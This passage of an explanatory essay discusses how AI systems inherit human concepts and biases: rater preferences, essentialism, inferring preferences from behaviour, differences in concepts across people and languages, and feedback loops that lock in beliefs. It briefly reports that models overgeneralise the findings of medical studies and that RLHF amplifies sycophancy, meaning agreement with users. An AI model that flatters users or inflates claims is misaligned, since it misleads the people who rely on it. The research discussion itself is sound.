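Three of the models, ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek, broadened conclusions in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Asking models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. In summaries of 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for models as for experts, whereas the experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

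Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers to cautious ones and that training passes this preference on to models, though they did not test this. If they are right, the models learned from the wrong human judgements, since the experts avoided the error. The Claude models in the study did not broaden conclusions significantly, so training on human text does not inevitably cause the problem. All the models are now well over a year old. The measure is also strict, because it counts a change of tense as a broader conclusion even where many readers would see no exaggeration.

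Raters have other systematic preferences, such as for long answers and for answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the preference for agreement. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers remove one bias from the reward, training puts more pressure on the others. It cites experiments in which reducing the reward for length made the system worse at predicting people's preferences and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted a longer answer.

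### Why more data does not remove the bias

Collecting more judgements reduces random error but leaves systematic error untouched. If each of n people makes an independent judgement, the expected squared error of their average is:

error = bias² + variance / n

Suppose raters overrate familiar answers by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20. The mean squared error of an average of 100 ratings is 40, of which 36 comes from the bias and 4 from random variation. With 10,000 ratings, the random part falls to 0.04, but the bias still contributes 36.

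*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) lists many sources of bias familiar from survey research. The people who agree to act as raters may differ from the people who will use the system. Respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, or to choose the first or last option in a list. A rating may only roughly measure what the designers care about. People's judgements may also change as they get used to AI answers, so that training on those judgements partly reproduces the influence of earlier systems.

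Rodemann and colleagues would rather have designers state principles in advance. One of their examples is transitivity, the rule that if you prefer x to y and y to z, you should prefer x to z. Most people accept this rule but break it when they face many options, usually because they lose track. A system that copies their choices will copy these inconsistencies. The alternative is to ask for some comparisons and infer the rest. Once someone says they prefer x to y and y to z, the system records that they prefer x to z without asking. This guarantees consistent results, but it can spread a mistake. If the person answered carelessly about y and z, the system will draw a false conclusion about x and z, and the person will have no chance to correct it.

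The researchers also ran a small experiment with GPT-2 XL, an old language model, comparing two methods of choosing each next word. One method scored higher on similarity to human writing, by 87 to 83. The other scored higher on stated standards of coherence and variety, by 90 to 82, and human evaluators found its text more coherent 66 per cent of the time. Copying human writing was therefore a poor way to satisfy human readers. But the final test was still people's judgements, so the experiment is weak evidence against relying on them.

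Rodemann and colleagues accept that training on human choices often gives good performance at low cost. They object only to priors that designers extract from behaviour, such as those learned from odd-one-out choices, and not to all built-in human concepts. Hand-written ontologies and written specifications are closer to the stated principles that Rodemann and colleagues recommend. Those methods avoid the biases of a sample of raters, but a stated principle can contain a mistaken category just as easily.

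### Sound reasoning with mistaken categories

*Psychological essentialism* is the tendency to assume that the members of a category share a hidden nature that makes them what they are and causes their visible features. In the 1980s the psychologist Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had altered to look and smell like a skunk. Younger children tended to say that it was now a skunk, but older ones had learned that appearance doesn't determine what kind of animal something is, and they insisted that it was still a raccoon.

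This assumption is useful for reasoning about animals. Someone who learns that one raccoon carries a disease has reason to be careful around the next. But biologists have found no hidden essence that every member of a species shares. Members vary, and populations change and sometimes interbreed. Cyc's rule that two biological groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other works well for mice and moose, but needs an exception for a bear with one grizzly parent and one polar bear parent.

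The assumption does more damage when people apply it to social groups. Richard Lewontin estimated in 1972 that about 85 per cent of human genetic diversity lies within populations, so one can infer little about most of a person's genes from their racial group. Someone who assumes that the group shares an inner nature will still draw conclusions about all its members from a few, which would be reasonable if the assumption were true.

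Kidney medicine shows how such a category can enter software. A standard formula from 2009 estimated kidney function from a blood test and multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. The multiplier reflected an average difference between the groups in the studies behind the formula. But a group average is a poor guide to one person's body, and race is a social classification that stands in for many different causes. In the United States, patients can start accumulating time on the transplant waiting list when their estimated function falls to 20 or below. A Black patient whose result would otherwise be 18 got an estimate of 20.9 and did not qualify. The arithmetic was correct, so checking it would not have helped. In 2021 a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended a formula without race.

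Language can encourage essentialism, the belief that members of a category share an inherent nature. Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek (2012) showed four-year-olds and adults a picture book about an invented group of people called Zarpies. Some heard general statements, such as that Zarpies are scared of ladybugs, while others heard the same thing about a particular Zarpie. Those who heard the general statements were more likely to think that Zarpies shared an inherent nature. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, models most often broadened a result by replacing a claim about the people studied with this kind of general statement. Summaries that overgeneralise in this way could therefore help to spread mistaken categories among readers.

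The mistake is easy to demonstrate in intuitive physics. Around 1980, Michael McCloskey and colleagues showed students a drawing of a spiral tube lying flat and asked what path a ball would take after shooting out of it. The ball travels in a straight line, but about half the students drew a curve. In interviews, many said that an object set in motion acquires a force that keeps it moving and gradually runs out. This belief resembles the medieval theory of *impetus*. No such force exists, although the theory neatly explains why a rolling ball slows down.

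Many of the students also believed that a ball dropped by a walking person falls straight down, but it keeps moving forward as it falls. If a robot carrying a ball at 1.5 metres per second drops it from a height of 1.2 metres, the ball takes about half a second to fall and travels about 74 centimetres forward in that time. A robot that believes dropped objects fall straight down will try to drop the ball into a bin by releasing it directly above the bin, and will miss even if it reasons flawlessly from that belief.

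People do not apply their ideas about motion consistently. Mary Kaiser and colleagues found in 1986 that some people who expected a ball to keep curving after it left a curved tube correctly expected water to leave a curved hose in a straight line. Designers who ask people to state their concepts may therefore get a worse theory than the one people use in familiar situations.

### Understanding a bias without sharing it

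An interpreter often needs to represent a mistaken concept in order to understand someone who holds it. Suppose a user riding with the robot says "let go when we're over the bin". The user wants the ball in the bin and believes that it will fall straight down. To work this out, the robot needs a model of the user's physics. To act on it, the robot needs correct physics, which tells it to let go 74 centimetres early. In outline:

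likely goal = what would explain the instruction, given the user's beliefs
action = what would achieve that goal, given the system's own best beliefs

In the maze experiments by Rane, Ho and colleagues, the joint method used people's mistaken picture of the maze only to infer their goals. The system did not have to plan its own route as if the notches were blocked. Building a human concept into the inference of goals helps a system interpret instructions, but if the same concept also controls planning, the system inherits the mistake. Whether the robot should explain the physics to the user, or ask before departing from the literal instruction, is a separate question.

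*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes earlier methods that infer a person's preferences while also modelling particular biases, such as caring too much about immediate rewards. Suppose someone sets an alarm for six every evening and switches it off every morning. A method that treats departures from rationality as random noise will assign a higher probability each time to the conclusion that this person doesn't want to get up, because the mistake is systematic. A method that allows for a bias towards immediate comfort can infer that they do want to get up but find it hard.

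### Why behaviour cannot separate bias from preference

Such methods work only if someone has told the system which biases to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the system cannot discover these biases from behaviour alone. They illustrate the problem with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two opposite aims. She may want to win money, and have concluded from the cards that she probably has the better hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens.

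We might hope to find out by watching Alice play more hands. Armstrong and Mindermann show that in general this won't be enough. They describe a person by preferences R and a planner p, which turns preferences into behaviour and includes all the person's biases:

behaviour = p(R)

Now define a reversed planner, −p, which does with any set of preferences what p would do with the opposite set. It follows that:

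(−p)(−R) = p(R)

So for any account of someone as sensibly pursuing certain aims, another account describes them as pursuing the opposite aims and getting everything backwards. The two accounts predict the same behaviour in every possible situation. The same applies to someone who always picks the more familiar of two stories:

| Assumption about how the person chooses | What the choices imply |
|---|---|
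| Picks the story they like more | They like familiar stories |
| Picks the story they like less | They like unusual stories |
| Picks the familiar story out of habit | Nothing about what they like |

The second assumption is absurd, but no choice of story could refute it. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because reversing both the planner and the preferences makes a description only slightly longer, so the absurd account is nearly as simple as the sensible one. An account on which the person has only fixed habits and no preferences is among the simplest. A realistic account has to be longer, because it must include details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it, and the result also assumes a reasonable programming language for measuring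 length. As with green and grue, we can't use simplicity to choose between accounts until someone has chosen a vocabulary.

This result means that a system that learns human concepts purely by observation may treat a bias as something people want. But it also supports building in some human assumptions. People regularly work out what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their conclusions often agree. The proof applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as approximately rational and which preferences are plausible. A system without any would have no reason to reject the backwards account of its users. But people from different cultures make partly different assumptions, so designers still have to choose among them.

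The proof is also relevant to typicality bias. We cannot tell from raters' choices alone whether they overrate familiar text or simply like it. To call this preference a bias, Zhang and colleagues must also assume that familiarity is not part of an answer's true quality. This assumption is plausible for a factual question but less so for a bedtime story.

### Using people's aspirations as the standard

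One possible normative assumption is that the standards people endorse on reflection matter more than their choices in the moment. On this basis, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should align AI with people's aspirations, not their flaws. Within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, they would train systems to be competent and let them adapt to users' values.

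Kazeev and Phan's main evidence is that people say they want accurate answers from AI but tend to reward answers that match what they already believe. For instance, people in rich countries underestimate the proportion of the world's children who are vaccinated, so a rater might mark down the correct figure. Kazeev and Phan therefore want developers to test systems against outcomes wherever possible, for example by scoring forecasts against what happens, so that pleasing a rater can't improve the score.

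This approach would work well for the falling ball, since anyone can see where it lands. It would help less with stories, where no outside event shows which is better. It may also miss a mistaken category if the test uses the same category. A system could get a perfect score by correctly reporting every patient's race, while the formula that used race still gave misleading results. Checking those results against which patients later developed kidney failure would be more likely to reveal the problem.

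Critics could object that accuracy, honesty and the other standards are the ideals of a particular culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that they defend these standards from within a tradition, but reply that each one rests on something other than popular opinion. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that reflection can be unstable. People sometimes change their minds about what is rational when someone argues with them, and even the order of questions can affect what they say they value. People's considered standards are probably still a better guide than their quick choices, but designers have to decide when someone has reflected enough.

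### When human shortcuts are efficient

Some apparent errors may be sensible ways of coping with limited time and information. Researchers who study *resource rationality* judge a way of thinking by weighing its results against the time and effort it takes. On this view, a shortcut that sometimes fails can be better than a careful method that takes too long or needs too much data.

The earlier formula for error shows why. Suppose we want to know how much food a particular animal needs. We could use the average for its kind, which happens to be wrong by 2 units for this animal, giving a squared error of 4 however little we know about the individual. Or we could measure the animal's needs directly, using an unbiased method with a standard deviation of 10. The average of n measurements then has a squared error of 100/n, so the average for its kind is more accurate until we have 25 measurements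 and less accurate after that.

This is a good reason not to remove every human bias from a system, but it doesn't show that a shortcut that works for people will work for a machine with more data and computing power. Armstrong and Mindermann add that it is extremely hard in practice to tell which biases are efficient. A shortcut may also have helped our ancestors survive without serving anything we want now.

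An interpreter may have much more data about the world than about what a particular user means. If it has millions of records of how balls fall or how kidneys fail, it has little reason to rely on intuitive physics or racial categories. But it may have only one sentence from a new user. A shortcut based on what people usually mean is then likely to be its best guide, even when the user is wrong about how the world works.

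## Whose concepts: differences between people, cultures and periods

An interpreter that relies on what people usually mean must draw on the usage of particular people. Its designers write the base vocabulary in one language, as one group of speakers uses it at one time. Anyone who uses words differently must then supply enough evidence to outweigh the prior, which is impossible if the prior rules out their meaning entirely.

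### A word slightly bluer than "green"

Williams objects to using English as the base vocabulary. Suppose French speakers use "vert" much as English speakers use "green", but for a range of colours slightly nearer to blue. "Vert" then surely means the slightly bluer colour. But English has a word for green and none for the slightly bluer colour, so on a theory that favours properties with English names, "vert" means green. Williams asks why anyone should pick English over French or Mandarin, or English as it is over English as it might have been.

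The scoring rule shows how the mistake arises. If the base vocabulary is English, green has length zero, while the bluer colour needs a definition like "(green and not yellowish) or (blue and greenish)", which has four connectives. When λ, the weight on length, is 1, the prior favours green by 55 to 1, just as it favoured green over grue.

Evidence corrects this mistake slowly, because the two candidates give the same answer for nearly every tile. Suppose they differ on only one tile in 50, and French speakers use "vert" correctly for these borderline tiles 70 per cent of the time. Each correct use shifts the odds towards the bluer colour by a factor of 7/3, and each slip shifts them back by the same factor. Ten borderline tiles would typically bring seven correct uses and three slips, for a net shift of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The robot would need about 12 borderline tiles, or about 600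 tiles in all, to reach even odds. Until then it would sort the borderline tiles as an English speaker would. If the base vocabulary were French, English speakers would have the same trouble.

For colours, designers could avoid the problem by defining categories on a continuous scale of hue. Green and the bluer category next to it would each be a single range, so they would be equally simple, while the definition of grue would still need a date. But nobody has a comparable scale for "abusive" or "urgent". For words like these, the size of the problem depends on how much people's concepts differ.

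### How far individuals differ

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured how much concepts differ among 1,799 people in the United States. Half judged animals and half judged politicians. Each person in the animal group had one target, such as "finch", and decided which animal in each of 36 pairs was more like it, for example a whale or a penguin. People saw every pair twice and gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, but two people picked at random agreed in only 50 per cent.

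The researchers then sorted people into groups with similar answers. Their statistical method adds a group only if doing so predicts the answers sufficiently better. They used the 88 per cent figure to set the expected amount of noise, so that careless answers alone would not create extra groups. They then applied a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, and concluded that even common nouns have at least 10 to 30 variants of meaning.

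The chance that two people share a variant of a concept ranged from 14 to 70 per cent for the animals and from 13 to 33 per cent for the politicians. In Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, Celeste Kidd, the senior researcher, put the chance for penguins at around 12 per cent, slightly below the published range.

People were also poor at noticing these differences. They expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. Even when hardly anyone shared their answer, most believed they were in the majority. A user who gives an ambiguous instruction will therefore often not realize that it needs explaining.

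These differences in how people judge similarity matter to an interpreter for a request like "find me more toys like this penguin", but not for "bring me the penguin". People who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale will still point to the same bird, and as Scientific American notes, no one confuses penguins with albatrosses.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* (Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd, 2019), tested what people think words apply to. It asked 104 people to classify borderline cases, such as whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child, and whether killing a murderer is justice or injustice. The answers suggested about five distinct concepts per word, with much the same number for everyday words like "day" as for political ones like "equality". The researchers chose cases to bring out as much disagreement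 as possible, so this is closer to a maximum than to a typical figure. It is still relevant to systems that moderate comments or apply rules, since much of the difficulty in such work lies in borderline cases.

Avoiding borderline cases would not remove all disagreement. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), 253 people adjusted cartoon faces to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible. Another 684 people then rated how well words such as "happy" and "sad" fitted 1,028 of the faces. The raters disagreed most about whether an ambiguous face showed a positive or a negative emotion. But their ratings of how happy a face was varied more for the faces designed to look happy than for the ambiguous ones. People can therefore agree that a word applies and still disagree about how strongly, which matters for an instruction such as "pick the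 happiest photo".

### Differences between languages and cultures

All these participants lived in the United States or answered questions in English. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared the words for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. The team used word embeddings, which represent words as points and place those that occur in similar contexts close together. For each word, they found its 100 nearest neighbours, translated them, and checked whether the translations were similarly close to the word's translation. "Beautiful" is fairly close to "colourful", "love" and "delicate" in English, but "beau" is much further from their French equivalents. The team correlated the closeness scores in the two languages, starting from each language in turn, and averaged the two results, so a score of 1 would mean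 a perfect match.

Words for numbers, times and close relatives had the highest scores, from 0.49 to 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, which is fairly high given that English compared with English, using two different collections of text, averaged only 0.53. "Feather" and "branch" scored only 0.12. The results contradict the natural assumption that words for concrete things translate best. Thompson and colleagues suggest that numbers and family terms match because each belongs to a tightly organised system. For example, "five" is related to "ten" in the same way that "cinco" is related to "diez".

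Languages matched better if their speakers had similar cultures, as measured by 92 non-linguistic traits. Culture, shared history and geography together accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in how well pairs of languages matched. Random errors in the method would not produce this pattern, so some of the differences are probably real. Still, the scores correlated only moderately (0.33) with people's ratings of how well Dutch and English words translate each other.

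Later studies only partly support this ranking. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, compared 196 basic concepts in 81 languages and also found that words for nature and motion matched less well than a group that included numbers, times and colours. But the gap was small, and no group matched well. On their scale, 0 means that two languages order similarities between concepts identically and 1 means that the orderings are unrelated. The averages ran from 0.87 to 0.98. They fed single words without context into two older language models, so some of the apparent difference between languages may come from the models. Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, studied 35 languages and found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones, contrary to what Thompson and colleagues found.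 Designers therefore don't yet have a reliable list of concepts that are safe to carry over from English.

Drawings show differences between people's concepts that a shared word can hide. Pera, Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts*, analysed 2.6 billion sketches from 236 countries and territories. They came from QuickDraw, an online game in which people have 20 seconds to draw a given concept while a neural network tries to recognise it. The 344 concepts typically had two common forms each. Almost everyone drew a doughnut the same way, but some people drew a whole pizza and others a slice. Drawings of phones ranged from landlines to several kinds of smartphone.

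The researchers then compared countries by how often their players drew each form. Countries with similar drawings tended to have similar values in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs. The match was 32 per cent closer than one based on word embeddings. Part of this advantage may arise because the word comparison represented each country only by its main language, so it couldn't distinguish Australia from the United States. Some of the common forms, such as a fish facing left rather than right, also have little to do with concepts.

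Other features of the data probably hide variation. The researchers had only the sketches that the network recognised, so any local form it had not learned would be missing. Players in the United States made 41 per cent of the sketches. A system trained on such data would mostly learn what Americans draw, unless its designers limited each country's share, as Pera and colleagues did in their analysis.

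### Do multilingual models rely on English concepts?

Designers can end up with an English base vocabulary without choosing one, because many language models learn mostly from English text. Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, is an extreme case. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) reports that 89 per cent of Llama-2's training text was English, and describes earlier work in which the model seemed to translate French into Chinese by way of English. Models adapted to Japanese relied on Japanese in the same way.

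The evidence comes largely from examining a model's intermediate layers. A language model processes text through a series of layers and normally produces a word only after the last one. Researchers can apply the final word-choosing step to an earlier layer to see which words that layer's output is closest to. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) did this while models translated between languages other than English. Llama-2's earlier layers often gave high probability to the English word. The effect was weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, two models with more multilingual training.

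Bayazit and colleagues also compared a model's internal state with its typical states for each language. This method found less English in the same layers, so the result depends partly on the method used. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports a more direct test. Researchers can steer a model by adding a pattern of activity to its internal state. On non-English prompts, patterns taken from English sentences steered the model better than patterns taken from sentences in the prompt's language.

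Even a strong English signal would not prove that a model uses English categories. A model might translate from French to Chinese through the word "green" and still register that "vert" is slightly bluer. Models' mistakes are better evidence. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025) tested models on words that look alike in two languages, and the models gave many Spanish, German and French words their English meanings. Reading the German word "Gift", which means poison, as a present would be a similar mistake.

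*Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) describes a subtler error. When researchers asked for five meanings of a word in another language, models sometimes ran out of correct ones and borrowed meanings from a dominant language. A model would make this error if it listed the side of a river as a meaning of the Spanish "banco", which can mean a bench or a financial bank. Stronger models gave more correct meanings before they started borrowing.

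Other results suggest that models learn something specific to each language. In *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), GPT and Gemini models answered questions better in the original language than in English translation. *CulturALL* (2026) reports that translating questions about particular cultures into English lowered accuracy by about 8 per cent. If these models converted everything into English concepts, translating the questions should have made little difference.

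Colour words offer a test close to Williams's example. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared how six models arrange colour descriptions in up to ten languages. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between different languages' arrangements ranged from 0.15 to 0.7, depending on the layer and model. Their similarity to the way people perceive colours was only 0 to 0.2. The models' shared colour concepts therefore seem to come more from language than from the structure of colour itself. The measurements can't distinguish real agreement between the languages from the influence of English on the others, and they don't show where a model puts the boundary of "vert".

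Overall, the more English dominates a model's training, the more English influence the model shows. But even with more balanced training, coverage can remain very uneven. The models examined in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shared 21 colour names in English and 22 in Chinese, but only 6 to 13 in most other languages. Speakers of those languages may get a cruder set of concepts, even if it isn't an English one.

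### What people share

Colour is also one of the best examples of concepts that different cultures share. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared colour words in 98 languages and found that the languages drew on a small set of categories. A language with only two basic colour words divided colours roughly into dark and light, and a language with a third usually added red. In a later survey of 110 unwritten languages, the shades that speakers picked as the best examples of their colour words tended to cluster near the best examples of English colour words.

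The boundaries of colour categories vary much more than their centres. Many languages have one word for both green and blue, while Russian has separate basic words for dark blue and light blue. A system with an English base vocabulary will therefore usually find the centre of another language's colour category, but may go wrong near its edges or miss a distinction altogether. These errors do limited damage in Williams's example, since most tiles are not borderline.

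Anthropologists have found similar agreement about plants and animals. In the 1920s the biologist Ernst Mayr found that people in the mountains of New Guinea had 136 names for what he counted as 137 species of bird. Alejandro López, Scott Atran and colleagues (1997) asked Itza' Maya in Guatemala and students in Michigan to sort their local mammals into groups. Both groups' classifications broadly resembled the scientific one, but the Maya and the students used them differently. The students expected a disease found in two very different mammals to affect mammals in general, whereas the Maya tended to reason from what they knew about where the animals lived and how they interacted.

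This helps to explain how people can have the same animals in mind and still score low for agreement in studies of word meaning. Mayr compared which birds a name covers, while word embeddings and similarity judgements also reflect what people associate with those birds. Agreement on what a word covers is usually enough for an instruction to fetch or count something. Designers can build in such categories with some confidence, but they have less reason to build in the associations.

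### Rules for choosing or combining concepts

Where people do differ, designers need a rule for deciding whose concepts to use. A majority vote seems fair, but it can produce a concept that nobody has. Suppose three people disagree about penguins:

| | Heavy | Noisy | Graceful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes |
| Chloe | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

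Each feature wins by two votes to one, so the majority vote describes penguins as heavy, noisy and graceful, although none of the three thinks of them that way.

Whether it matters that nobody holds the majority concept depends on the task. The majority concept has one feature wrong for each of the three people, or three errors in all. Ana's concept has none wrong for Ana but two wrong for each of the others, or four in all. The majority concept is therefore better if each feature counts separately, as when a system predicts answers to questions about penguins. If a concept is useful only when every feature is right, Ana's is better because it works for her, while the majority concept works for nobody.

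The result is worse if the features are linked. Suppose all three people believe that nothing can be heavy, noisy and graceful at once. Each person's answers fit this belief, but the majority's answers contradict it. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee consistent answers to such linked questions if it counts everyone equally and decides every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

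Rankings cause similar trouble. Earlier, three ways of interpreting "rock", "tree" and "human" formed a cycle, with each ranked above one of the others and below the other. Williams compares this to a paradox of voting and notes that Hansen and Morreau have since argued that a version of Arrow's theorem applies. Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more options meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem was originally about voters, so it applies directly when designers try to combine the rankings of several people.

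Averaging has the same weakness as voting. If some people draw a whole pizza and others draw a slice, the average is a shape that few people would draw. Marti and colleagues cite a 1960s observation that the "average person" in a study may not resemble any actual participant. A system can instead keep the whole spread of opinion, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did when they trained a model to reproduce people's uncertainty. This represents a group more accurately, but still not an individual. If a question about finches divides people evenly, the right prediction for a stranger is a 50 per cent chance of each answer. But most people answer consistently, so a system that had a user's earlier answer could predict their answer to the same question with about 88 per cent accuracy.

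For private requests, the user's own concepts are the obvious standard. If Ana asks for a picture of a typical penguin, the system should draw what Ana considers typical, even if other people would disagree. The main difficulty is learning her concept from a few sentences, and a prior based on other people's concepts is a reasonable place to start.

Personal concepts work badly for shared rules. Suppose a factory tells its sorting robot to reject cracked tiles, and the robot applies each supervisor's own idea of "cracked". The same tile might pass under one supervisor and fail under another. If people are evenly divided over a tile, the chance that ten supervisors would all agree on it is 1 in 512. The supervisors might not notice the problem, because people tend to assume that others share their judgements.

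When a rule depends on each person's own concepts, people also have a reason to choose convenient meanings, so a rule that applies to everyone needs a meaning that no single person can change. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables, because importers paid tax on vegetables. It ruled that they were vegetables, although botanists call them fruit, and Marti and colleagues cite the decision as an example of a court following a word's ordinary meaning. If each importer's own concept had settled the matter, importers could easily have avoided the tax by calling tomatoes fruit.

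The local community's usage can provide such a meaning. Relying on it also fits Kripke's suggestion that a community keeps its speakers to a rule by correcting them. But designers have to decide which community counts. A nurse in Montreal may belong to a hospital, a profession, a city and two language groups, each with its own usage. Grouping people by country is convenient because internet addresses reveal where they are, as in the QuickDraw data, but it hides how minorities differ. The relevant community is usually the people the rule affects, such as those who post in a forum or work in a factory.

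Experts' concepts are appropriate when speakers mean to defer to experts. Someone who asks a jeweller's system whether a ring is gold wants to know about the metal, even if they couldn't tell gold from fool's gold. But experts also use some ordinary words in special ways. Martí and colleagues point out that toxicologists call anything that could cause harm a "hazard", including water, which is harmful in excess. An interpreter that used this concept for everyone would remove the drinking water if told to "clear the hazards from the kitchen". Even an interpreter that understands the user perfectly may have to handle expert categories that contradict the user's.

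No single rule about whose concepts to use is right for every instruction. "Remove the abusive comments" may call for the user's own concept of abuse for a personal inbox, the community's for a public forum, and a lawyer's for a court order. A system with one fixed base vocabulary can't make these distinctions, so designers should at least let the context select among several vocabularies.

### Concepts that arrive late

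Whichever group designers choose, its concepts will change. In the mid-1970s Carmita Wood left a job at Cornell University after a senior scientist repeatedly made unwanted sexual advances toward her. When she claimed unemployment benefit, the form required a reason for leaving. She had no ready term for what had happened and gave her reasons as personal, and the state refused the claim. In 1975 Wood and other women, including Lin Farley, settled on the name "sexual harassment". The philosopher Miranda Fricker later used the case to argue that people suffer an injustice when their society lacks the concepts to make sense of their experience.

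An interpreter with a base vocabulary from 1970 would have had similar trouble. It could have expressed the concept by combining older words, but the scoring rule penalises long definitions. If the definition needed five connectives and "flirting" needed none, then with λ at 1 the prior would make "flirting" about 150 times as probable. An interpreter with a soft prior could correct this as people explained themselves. A concept bottleneck that sorted complaints into a fixed list would have put Wood's under "personal reasons", and nobody could have told from its records that a category was missing.

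Scientific vocabularies change too. Williams describes Hartry Field's argument that the way physicists used "mass" before the twentieth century fitted two quantities equally well. One is an object's mass at rest, and the other also includes its energy of motion. A vocabulary from that time would have a single entry for quantities that later physicists needed to distinguish.

An out-of-date vocabulary might also slow conceptual change, if people learn their concepts from systems that learned theirs from people. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a related process for beliefs. A group of people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity, and everyone keeps receiving new evidence about it. The people and the system also learn from each other's beliefs. But the people treat the system as an independent source, so they count their own earlier opinions again when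 the system repeats them.

Let N be the number of people plus the one system, a the weight that the system gives to each person's belief, and b the weight that each person gives to the system's. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain never to settle on the truth if:

(N − 1) × a × b > 1

Below this threshold, people's own evidence eventually leads them to the right answer. The left-hand side is the factor by which repeated opinions grow with each round of the loop. If it is 1.1, confidence from repetition grows about 14,000-fold in 100 rounds, whereas ordinary evidence grows only 100-fold. Chance errors in the first few rounds can then outweigh everything people learn later.

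With 100 people and one system, weights of just over 0.1 are enough to reach the threshold. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each source tends to fall as a group grows. If the system counts all its users together as one person's worth of evidence, a is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes b > 1, so the group goes wrong only if people trust the system more than they trust themselves.

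They also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised their views. On all four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, the group ended up near one extreme. This shows that the process can happen, but the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence that might have changed their views.

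The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations with OpenAI's GPT models over roughly a year. They measured the diversity of concepts in the users' messages, mainly those about morality, politics and religion. Diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, as the hypothesis predicts. When the team followed the most active users individually, all six estimates were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. They say they don't know why the drops occurred. Users may have started giving the newer models a narrower range of tasks.

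None of this directly tests what happens when designers fix a vocabulary. In the model, people can already state the question and only have to estimate the answer, whereas Wood lacked a term for the problem itself. A fixed vocabulary isn't updated from its users' judgements, so it can't create the loop that the theorem describes. The theorem applies better to a prior that designers keep re-estimating from people who have grown used to the system. Designers might collect new similarity judgements every year and find that they increasingly match the system's, because people learned some of their categories from it. They could check for this by including judgements from people who rarely use such systems.

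## Correcting users whose categories are wrong

Someone who says "whales are fish" may be using "fish" for anything with fins that lives in the sea, in which case the statement is true. Or they may mean the same group as a biologist does and be wrong about whales. An interpreter has to choose between these readings before it can determine whether the user needs correcting. The more strongly it favours the user's own categories, the more often it will treat the user as right.

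### How an interpretation can remove a mistake

An interpreter that judges fit by what people say can adopt their mistakes. If a user calls whales fish, a meaning of "fish" that includes whales fits better than one that excludes them. A prior based on the user's categories also favors that meaning, because its definition is short in those categories. The interpreter therefore chooses it and treats "whales are fish" as true. In the extreme case, an interpreter could find each user a set of categories that made everything they said true.

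A prior that favours objectively natural categories can have the opposite effect. Newton held that an object's mass doesn't depend on its speed, and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. In modern physics, no single quantity fits both claims. Rest mass doesn't depend on speed, but multiplying it by velocity gives too little momentum. Relativistic mass, which includes the energy of motion, gives the right momentum but grows with speed. The two are almost equal for a cart or a planet, but at 60 per cent of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 25 per cent larger.

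We could still make both of Newton's claims true by taking "mass" to mean rest mass in some sentences and relativistic mass in others. Williams points out that we don't want to do this, because past scientists would then have said true things about something uninteresting. We prefer to say that Newton was talking about a real quantity and had some false beliefs about it. Physicists now generally use "mass" for rest mass, so on this view Newton was wrong about momentum at high speeds.

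A human base vocabulary doesn't give this result. English has one basic word for mass, so a prior that measures length in English can only favour "mass". Williams notes that this doesn't settle which of the two quantities the word stands for.

### Whether whale oil was fish oil

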